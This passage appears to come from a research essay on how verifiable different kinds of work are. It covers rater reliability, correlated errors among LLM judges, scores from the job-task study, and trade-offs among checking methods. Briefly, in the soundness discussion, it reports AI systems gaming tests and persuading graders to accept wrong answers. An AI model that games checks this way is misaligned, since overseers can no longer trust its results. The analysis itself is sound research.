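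The correlation between two raters estimates reliability if both measure the same true score and their errors have equal variance and are unrelated. For the two raters who each accepted 90 outputs, this correlation happens to equal kappa, 0.11. Under those conditions, either rater's verdicts could correlate at most 0.33, the square root of 0.11, with whether the outputs are right. But kappa and Krippendorff's alpha don't always equal reliability, so the square root of a published agreement figure isn't always a valid upper limit.

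Averaging several raters raises the limit. If one rater has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three with independent errors has a reliability of 0.75, and the limit rises from 0.71 to 0.87.

Reliability sets only an upper limit on how well a rating can predict something. With a reliability of 0.55, a NeurIPS committee's average score could correlate at up to 0.74 with a paper's later influence. Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of only 0.05 between review scores and a citation-based measure, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Comparing this figure with 0.74 is somewhat unfair, because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which lowers both reliability and correlation. Scores did correlate with citations among rejected papers that were later published elsewhere.

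The true score is whatever the ratings have in common, including any mistake that all the raters make, so it can differ from the truth. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* proves a related result for a different coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, and stresses that such proofs don't depend on what the true score represents.

The limit can also fail if a rater's "error" is related to the criterion. Suppose two friends rate 20 films from their trailers, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.2. The limit would be 0.45, yet each friend's ratings might perfectly predict which films that friend will enjoy. Their differences in taste count as error in the theory, but here the ratings should capture those differences.

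Some reliability coefficients don't measure the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, which measures how consistently a test's items distinguish between test-takers. When one language model scored answers against several yes-or-no criteria, KR-20 was 0.52, but a scorer that made no errors would have had the same value, so the figure mostly described the answers. A study with one judge and one set of instructions also can't show how much verdicts vary between judges.

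### Raters who make the same mistakes

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models used as judges. A good judge should keep its verdict when an irrelevant detail changes and revise it when something important changes. A judge that gives every answer seven out of ten passes the first test but fails the second.

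Errors that raters share make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answers for the 1,000 items were the majority verdicts of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth about

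n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ at 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.2. More judges with equally correlated errors could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong, meaning they differed from the human majority. If the judges' errors were independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, but ambiguous items can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were also equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where each item has a fixed right answer.

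Judges with less correlated errors aren't necessarily better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better of two responses. These are their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, each with two sets of instructions | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
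| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models had the most strongly correlated errors, but their majority vote was the most accurate. The number of independent judges a panel is equivalent to measures how much information the extra votes add, not how often the panel is right. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

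Some of the 0.56 correlation may come from mistakes in the reference answers. If 4% of those answers were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of pairs, the judges would appear about 92% accurate. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because nearly all the judges would seem wrong whenever the reference was wrong. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference answers and saw little change in the correlation. But they used the panel of small models, which make so many mistakes that a few wrong references have little effect on the correlation.

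Using models from different developers doesn't reliably make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, errors were correlated almost as strongly across developers (0.39) as within one (0.44). *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks product information for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.34 across developers and 0.53 within one. Its 21 combinations of model and instructions were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel still beat every individual judge. In Kohli's study, the best judge roughly matched or beat the full panel.

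Ignoring these correlations can also change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one set of responses. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

### Finding out why raters disagree

Two raters may disagree because the instructions are unclear, the raters lack a fact, one has made a mistake, or they value different things. Only a difference in values belongs in the subjective part of Majumdar's gap.

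HealthBench provides some evidence that raters disagree more when a question is unclear or incomplete. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Physicians' disagreement was 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, and 28.0% where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant information. Where the evidence was uncertain, physicians could presumably still agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty.

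These labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The questions may also have differed in other ways. For example, physicians disagreed unusually often about whether an answer should have asked for more context, and that criterion probably came up more when context was missing. A stronger test would be to add the missing facts to a random half of the questions and check whether disagreement fell.

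In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers, and they reached different decisions on 203 of them. Afterward, area chairs, who make recommendations based on the reviews, could read the other committee's reviews of these papers. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other was right. Some disagreements had a factual cause, such as an error in a proof that only one committee had noticed. The responses covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and the area chairs had a reason to defend decisions they had already announced.

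A rater may also disagree with their own earlier verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement among them comes from this kind of inconsistency.

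Each of these designs helps to isolate one cause:

| Design | Likely cause if it changes or explains the verdicts |
|---|---|
| The same rater judges the same output again weeks later | Inconsistency within one person |
| A random half of the raters get clearer instructions | Poor instructions |
| A random half of the cases include more evidence | Missing information |
| Raters exchange reasons, then judge again in private | A mistake or fact that one of them had missed |
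| Raters answer questions of fact and of value separately | Different values, if they agree only on the facts |
| Researchers mix in outputs whose correctness they know | Shared mistakes, if raters agree on a wrong verdict |

Repeat ratings are especially useful because they offer a simple way to separate stable disagreement from inconsistency. Suppose two raters disagree with each other on 22% of outputs. If each also reverses 22% of their own verdicts when rating the outputs again, they have no stable differences of opinion and are just inconsistent. If each reverses only 4%, most of the disagreement is stable and needs another explanation. This works only if the raters don't remember their first verdicts.

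Agreement after discussion is harder to interpret, because raters may agree out of politeness or deference. Researchers can guard against this by having two groups discuss the same outputs separately. If discussion helps people find the right answer, the groups' verdicts should move closer together. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two committees' scores for the same papers was 0.575 before discussion and authors' replies, and 0.586 afterwards. The discussion and replies therefore barely brought the committees' scores closer together, though some authors had put more effort into replying to the committee that seemed more favourable.

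Appointing someone to settle disagreements doesn't reveal why the raters disagreed. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judge the answers to 159 items. To assess one physician, the researchers compare that physician's verdicts with those the other two share, or with a fourth physician's where those two disagree. This always produces a reference verdict, but the fourth physician may have spotted an error or may take a different view of acceptable risk.

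Separating facts from values can show when more evidence won't resolve a disagreement. Two planners might accept the same forecasts of a tram line's cost, passengers and effect on traffic, and still disagree about whether to build it because one cares more about people without cars. After the line opens, they could check the forecasts against what happened, but the results might not change either planner's mind about whether it was worth the money.

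## Cross-domain ratings: one ordering or several

Testing whether different properties of checks rank domains in the same order requires scores for many kinds of work on several properties. The largest set of such scores comes from research on jobs. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, first released in May 2026 and later revised, Philip Moreira Tomei and Bouke Klein Teeselink estimate which tasks AI systems could learn through reinforcement learning. Whether a task can be learned this way depends largely on how well someone can score the results.

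### Eight scores for each task

The tasks come from O\*NET, a database that lists 17,951 tasks in 894 US occupations. In the revised version, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash read each task with its job title and decided whether a person could do it mainly by digital means. Laying stone fails this test. The model then scored each task that passed from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

1. Verification: whether a program can check the result or experts have to argue about it.
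2. Simulation: how cheaply software can imitate the setting.
3. Observability: how much of the relevant information is available in digital form.
4. Variability: how similar one instance of the task is to the next.
5. Decision depth: how few decisions depend on earlier ones.
6. Feedback: how soon, how often and how specifically it arrives.
7. Tool access: whether software can operate the tools directly.
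8. Tangibility: whether the work leaves a concrete output to grade.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink ran a principal component analysis on the 10,045 tasks with complete scores. The analysis finds the weighted average of the eight scores that varies most from task to task, then the next one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component would explain 12.5% of the variation if the eight scores were unrelated, but the first explains 69.0% and the second 13.2%. The figures were similar in the original version, which used an older model as the rater, at 65.0% and 11.0%.

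The first component gives positive weight to every dimension, while the second is almost entirely tool access. Tool access correlates only weakly with the other seven dimensions (−0.03 to 0.26). Those seven correlate with one another at about 0.75 on average, judging by the overall consistency Tomei and Klein Teeselink report (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.919). A single component would therefore explain at least 78% of the variation in those seven.

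This is the best evidence so far for a single scale. The analysis is also fairer because it leaves out the tasks that failed the first test. These all get an overall score of zero, and a large group of zeros can make any two measures look similar. For example, the overall score correlates at 0.91 with an older measure of whether language models could halve the time a job's tasks take, but at only 0.38 when both measures exclude the physical tasks.

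### Reasons the scores might agree too well

Gemini gave all eight scores in one reply. Before scoring, it had to name the main obstacle to verifying the task and predict which dimension would score lowest. Every dimension's scale also ran from infeasible for reinforcement learning to ideal. A rater who has decided that a task is unsuitable may mark it down on every dimension, which psychologists call a halo effect.

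Suppose each score is a true score plus a general impression of the task, and the impression has h times the variance of a true score. A true correlation of r then appears as

(r + h) / (1 + h)

With h = 1, a shared impression would make a true correlation of 0.5 look like 0.75. It would also give tool access correlations of about 0.5 with the other dimensions, even if it were truly unrelated to them. The observed correlations average only 0.11. If tool access is in fact unrelated, that suggests an h of about 0.12 and a true average correlation of about 0.72 among the other seven dimensions. An impression that affected every score equally therefore can't explain much of the alignment, though one that affected only the dimensions that sound like verifiability could. Researchers could test this by giving each dimension to a separate rater who doesn't see the other seven scores.

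The definitions overlap too. The lowest score for verification describes work with "no inspectable artifact", which is nearly what a low score for tangibility means. The feedback dimension combines timing with granularity. An essay returned the next morning with a single mark gets fast but coarse feedback, while a five-year trial that reports 12 measures gets slow but detailed feedback. Both could score 5 despite this difference.

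The eight dimensions omit worst-case soundness, coverage and public verifiability because Tomei and Klein Teeselink were asking how feasible it is to train a model, not how far to trust its work. Nuclear reactor operators score high in their ratings because instruments give them immediate feedback. This feedback helps with training, but someone deciding whether to let an AI system run a reactor would also need to know which dangerous actions the instruments would fail to detect.

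Nobody has compared the eight scores with human ratings on the same dimensions. When GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 repeated the whole exercise, the three models' overall scores for tasks had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. This agreement could partly reflect shared mistakes, as with the nine language models that were equivalent to about two independent judges. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) compared model and human ratings on a different measure. Gan had a model score 19,265 task statements for how far each involves producing something rather than judging it. On a random 200 statements, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average rating of four people who hadn't seen those scores. The four people disagreed substantially, and the model predicted the average of any three better than the fourth did. Gan concludes that no single correct score exists for a task, so the most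 a comparison can show is that a model rates about as well as a person.

### Measurements of what people chose

Another way to compare domains is to measure how much of people's judgement a check can reproduce. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts along with records of people's choices, such as which patches a software project merged, which papers won prizes and which jokes got votes. They built three predictors for each of 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. The first used only measurements a program can make. The second added criteria a language model can score from a written description, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. The third also learned directly from the texts and the choices.

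The second predictor did better than the first in every field, and the third did better than the second. Where written criteria captured less of people's preferences, programs usually did too (correlation 0.63). Humour was the exception, since written criteria were much better than programs at predicting which jokes people liked.

Part of the 0.63 may come from the design. The second predictor includes all the information in the first, so programs alone should never capture more than programs and criteria together. The share that the written criteria missed also varied widely within fields, from 8% to 26% across tasks in mathematics and from 8% to 28% in software, so neither field sits at a single point on this scale. These figures measure what people preferred rather than what was correct, and a project can reject a correct patch.

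### How often one domain dominates another

Correlations between dimensions measure how scores tend to vary together, but ranking two domains without choosing weights requires one to dominate the other. A domain dominates another if it scores no worse on any dimension and better on at least one. Two domains are comparable if either dominates the other. A domain that scores 5, 4 and 3 on three dimensions dominates one that scores 4, 4 and 2. If the second domain's last score were 4 instead, neither would dominate, because each would score higher than the other on one dimension.

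Suppose there are k independent dimensions and no ties. One of the two domains must be better on the first dimension. It dominates only if it is also better on each of the other k − 1, and each of those is a fair coin toss. The chance that two random domains are comparable is therefore

(1/2)^(k−1) = 2^(1−k)

With six dimensions this is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If the dimensions are perfectly correlated, it is 100%.

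A correlation of 0.5 also has a simple answer if the scores follow a bell curve. The differences between two domains then behave like k random numbers that all have the same extra number subtracted from them. All k differences are positive only if the extra number is the smallest of the k + 1, and all are negative only if it is the largest. The chance of one or the other is 2/(k + 1), or 29% for six dimensions. For a correlation of 0.75, a numerical calculation gives 49%:

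| Correlation between any two of six dimensions | Pairs of domains that are comparable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 49% |
| 1 | 100% |

If seven dimensions had a correlation of 0.75, like the seven in the job ratings, about 46% of task pairs would be comparable, meaning that their order would be the same on every dimension. Adding a nearly independent eighth dimension, like tool access, would cut this to about 23%. Ties between whole-number scores would raise that figure, perhaps to a third. So even though one component explains 69% of the variation, most pairs of tasks probably have no order that holds on all eight dimensions.

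### Five domains on six properties

The table below scores five domains on the properties that the job ratings leave out, as well as on cost, delay and agreement. The scores run from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. They are judgements based on the evidence for each property, and each row assumes a particular checker:

- Formal proof: a person has fixed the statement, and a kernel checks the proof.
- Tested code: an AI system repairs a program and can see the tests that check it.
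- Resolved forecasts: someone scores a set of yes-or-no forecasts about the coming year once the answers are known.
- Drug efficacy: a randomised trial measures whether a cancer drug makes patients live longer.
- Expert-judged essays: two specialists grade an essay on policy.

| | Worst-case soundness | Coverage | Cost | Delay | Public verifiability | Agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
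| Formal proof | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Tested code | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Resolved forecasts | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Drug efficacy | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Expert-judged essays | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

On worst-case soundness, formal proof scores 5 because a false proof can pass only by exploiting a bug in the kernel. Forecasts and drug trials score 4 because producers can seldom make an event happen or keep patients alive to pass the check, though a forecaster can pick easy questions and a drug company can pick a weak treatment for comparison. Tested code scores 2 because GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks that no correct program could pass. Essays score 1 because training a model on stand-ins for human judgement led readers to accept about two-thirds of its wrong answers. Specialists with more time would do better, but nobody has shown that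 they would resist an essay written to persuade them.

Forecasts score 5 for coverage because the event is exactly what the forecast was about. Proofs score 4 because a formal statement can differ slightly from what people meant. Trials also score 4 because they measure survival, which is most of what patients want but leaves out how they feel. Essays score 3 because specialists can consider anything in them except whether their advice would work. Code scores 2 because maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests.

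Checking a proof, running tests on code and looking up whether a forecast came true take very little work, so proofs, code and forecasts score 5 for cost. An essay scores 3 because each specialist who grades it may need an hour or more, and a clinical trial scores 1 because it needs hundreds of patients. For delay, proofs and code score 5, an essay that takes an afternoon to grade scores 4, forecasts for the coming year score 2, and a trial that lasts several years scores 1.

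On public verifiability, proofs and forecasts score 5 because anyone can run a proof checker or look up what happened. Tests score 4 because people first have to install the right software. Essays score 2 because anyone can read an essay but few can judge it. Trials score 1 because checking one from the start takes statistical training and confidential patient records. On agreement, domains checked by programs score 5 because the programs nearly always return the same verdict twice. Forecasts and trials score 4 because people sometimes dispute a question's wording or an analyst's choices. Essays score 2, in line with the kappa of about 0.33 between conference committees.

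The table omits completeness because completeness depends on whether the producer has to supply a proof or certificate. It omits locality because checking in small parts mainly reduces effort and mistakes, which the table already covers.

Four of the ten pairs are comparable. Formal proof dominates code, drug efficacy and essays, and forecasts dominate drug efficacy. If the six dimensions were independent, the expected number of comparable pairs would be 0.3, so the dimensions seem to agree more than chance would produce. But three of the four comparable pairs involve formal proof, and only one of the six pairs among the other four domains is comparable. Five hand-picked domains are weak evidence about domains in general, but they show that one domain can be clearly best even when the others can't be put in a single order.

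### Three rules for combining the scores

A ranking of all five domains needs a rule for weighing one property against another. These are the results of three simple rules:

| Rule | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Highest average | Proof; forecasts; code; drug efficacy and essays tied |
| Highest minimum (compare each domain's lowest score) | Proof; forecasts and code tied; drug efficacy and essays tied |
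| Soundness first (use the average only to break ties) | Proof; forecasts; drug efficacy; code; essays |

None of these rules ranks a dominated domain above the one that dominates it, so two rules can rank a pair in opposite orders only when neither domain dominates the other. This is the case for tested code and drug efficacy. Code has the higher average because it is fast and cheap to check, but drug trials score higher on soundness.

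The average treats every step on every scale as equally large, which the scores don't justify. Going from 1 to 2 on delay might save three years, while going from 4 to 5 might save an afternoon. The average also lets a good score make up for a bad one. Drug efficacy would rank above code only if soundness counted more than five times as much as each of the other properties.

Comparing domains by their lowest scores avoids this trade but ignores their other scores. Drug efficacy and essays tie at 1, although drug efficacy is slow and expensive to check and essay checks are easy to fool. Ranking by soundness first can be just as extreme, because the slightest advantage in soundness outweighs any saving in time or money.

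Changing any single score by one point leaves formal proof first under all three rules. It also leaves code ahead of drug efficacy by average and behind it when soundness comes first, so the disagreement between the rules doesn't depend on a borderline score. Other results are less stable. Drug efficacy and essays tie on average, and almost any change to either row would break the tie. Lowering the forecasts' soundness from 4 to 3 would put drug efficacy above them under the soundness-first rule.

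Changing one score by one point leaves three to five of the ten pairs comparable. If formal proof scored 5 for coverage, for example, it would dominate all the other domains. Five pairs can switch between comparable and not comparable this way, while proof and essays are always comparable. The other four pairs are never comparable, which is stronger evidence against a single ordering than the total number of comparable pairs: code and forecasts, code and drug efficacy, forecasts and essays, and drug efficacy and essays.

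### Why the properties tend to line up

Exact rules improve several properties of a check at once. When people agree on the rules of a logic, a computer can apply them, so checking is fast and consistent, takes little effort, and is open to anyone. Fast feedback also improves human checkers, as with the nurses Kahneman and Klein discuss. Heavy use can make a checking program more accurate, because forty hours of extra work on it is easier to justify if it will run a million times.

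Majumdar makes a more theoretical case for one ordering and links his three classes of task to classes of computational problem. Fully verifiable tasks correspond to P, the problems that a computer can solve efficiently. Ideally verifiable tasks correspond to NP, with the missing context as the certificate that makes a solution easy to check. Unverifiable tasks correspond to problems that have no efficient checker.

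This ordering fits two of the five domains poorly. Majumdar counts formal proof as fully verifiable, but finding a proof can be very hard even when checking it is easy. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n lines is a standard NP problem and probably isn't in P. For a forecast, the certificate is a record of what happened. Checking that record takes almost no computation, but it won't exist for a year, and complexity theory leaves out this wait because it counts only steps of computation.

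### Why they come apart

Improving one property can make another worse. Tumour scans speed up verdicts on cancer drugs, and narrow criteria help raters agree, but both reduce coverage. Hiding the tests makes it harder for code to pass by cheating, but it also stops outsiders from running the check.

The clearest evidence of such trade-offs comes from robots, whose tasks the job ratings exclude. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods of judging a robot's behaviour and compares them on availability (how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are) and credibility (how informative a high score is about the task). People's verdicts are costly and infrequent, but close to the task's purpose. Models trained to judge can score every moment of a recording, but may fail on situations unlike their training data. Signals inside the robot's own model, such as its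 uncertainty, are the easiest to get and the least direct. Wan and colleagues conclude that credibility falls as availability rises.

The conclusion is plausible, but it has exceptions. In a simulator, a program can read the exact position of every object, so a rule such as "the cup is on the shelf" is both easy to check and credible. The same is true of substituting an answer into linear equations, one of the easy checks that Kawada and Kellis list. A survey of methods can also make the trade-off between effort and credibility look stronger than it is. Few people would publish a way of judging robots that was both laborious and unreliable, and the absence of such methods can create an apparent trade-off even if effort and credibility are unrelated.

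Even a strong trade-off among robot checkers would not contradict the alignment in the job ratings. Suppose one domain has a cheap checker that scores 5 for cheapness and 3 for soundness, and an expensive one that scores 3 and 5. In another domain, the cheap checker scores 3 and 1, and the expensive one scores 1 and 3. The cheaper checker is less sound within each domain, but the first domain averages 4 on both properties and the second averages 2, so cheapness and soundness rise together across domains.

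A rater who scores "testing cancer drugs" one property at a time might think of tumour scans for speed and of survival for coverage. The domain would then score well on both, even though no single check has both properties. Fixing one checker for each row avoids this problem, but the scores then depend on which checker is chosen. A trial based on tumour scans instead of survival might score 2 for coverage instead of 4 and gain a point each for cost and delay, so the average would stay at 2.5 even though the test is very different.

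A domain's scores on these properties can also depend on what counts as the output. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) points out that a final answer can be quick and easy to check while the steps that led to it are not. Mathematics with an answer key therefore has a different row of scores from mathematics in which the reasoning has to be right. The paper adds that engineering, which many people regard as verifiable, may need compute-heavy solvers or slow simulators.

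### Does the purpose settle the weights?

Someone who knows what a check is for can ignore some of the properties. Karpathy and Wei, for instance, leave out public verifiability, which training doesn't need. The remaining properties often each have to meet a minimum, rather than being weighed against each other. In training, perfect coverage can't make up for a verdict that arrives a year late.

Three sets of requirements give three different lists of domains. A developer who needs millions of verdicts might require at least 4 for both cost and delay, which leaves proof and tested code. A client deciding this week whether to pay for a piece of work might require at least 4 for delay and 3 for coverage, which leaves proof and essays, since tested code fails on coverage. A public body overseeing a producer it doesn't trust might require at least 4 for both soundness and public verifiability,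 which leaves proof and forecasts.

But the purpose doesn't fully determine the requirements. A health service is also a buyer, yet it can wait several years for good evidence about a drug and needs soundness more than speed. With a minimum of 4 for soundness and coverage, its list would be proof, forecasts and drug efficacy, and only proof is also on the other client's list. Even in training, the right balance changes over time. According to the equation from Rad and colleagues, a strict checker is better while most answers are wrong and a lenient one is better when most are right.

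The number of outputs matters as well. Gan models a group of reviewers who can't keep up with everything they receive. If machines can do a share m of the checking, V is the reviewers' capacity, G is the number of outputs and κ is the human effort that each one needs, the share that gets checked is

m + (1 − m) · V / (κG)

up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose machines can do 20% of the checking and the reviewers can handle half of the rest. Then 60% gets checked. If the number of outputs doubles, this falls to 40%, but if machines can do all the checking, it stays at 100%. Checking cost therefore deserves far more weight from someone who oversees a thousand outputs a day than from someone buying one. The model is only about capacity and doesn't include how often the machines or the reviewers are wrong.

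Verifiability alone isn't enough to predict how much human work remains. Liang adds novelty as a second dimension, because being able to check an answer doesn't determine what to ask for. His examples include boilerplate writing and a new algorithm that comes with a set of tests. With novelty ν = 0.5 and verifiability v = 0.9 for the algorithm, his formula for human effort gives 0.165 per decision. With ν = 0.05 and v = 0.1 for the boilerplate, it gives 0.111. These values are only illustrative, but they show how a less verifiable task can need less human effort.

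### The producer changes the scores

The 2 for tested code assumes that the code comes from an AI system that can see the tests and may try to get around them. Code from a conscientious programmer who never sees the tests might deserve a 4. The average for code would then rise to 4.2, the same as for forecasts, and code would rank above drug efficacy even with soundness first. This two-point change would remove the disagreement between the rules, while a one-point change would not.

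A weak producer can make a task look less verifiable than it is. When 12 language models tried to reproduce an experiment from 2018, the early ones failed so completely that a pass-or-fail check could not have separated their attempts. Someone rating the task in 2023 might have given it a low score for feedback. Later models got enough right for the task's 14 requirements to distinguish better attempts from worse ones, although neither the task nor the requirements had changed.

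Tomei and Klein Teeselink try to allow for this by telling the rater to assume a capable model and to consider methods that could plausibly exist within five years. Their scores are therefore partly forecasts, and they also depend on which model does the rating. On a scale from 0 to 100, tasks that could be done digitally averaged 52.0 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 59.6 with GLM-5.3, although both models used the same rubric and ranked occupations almost identically.
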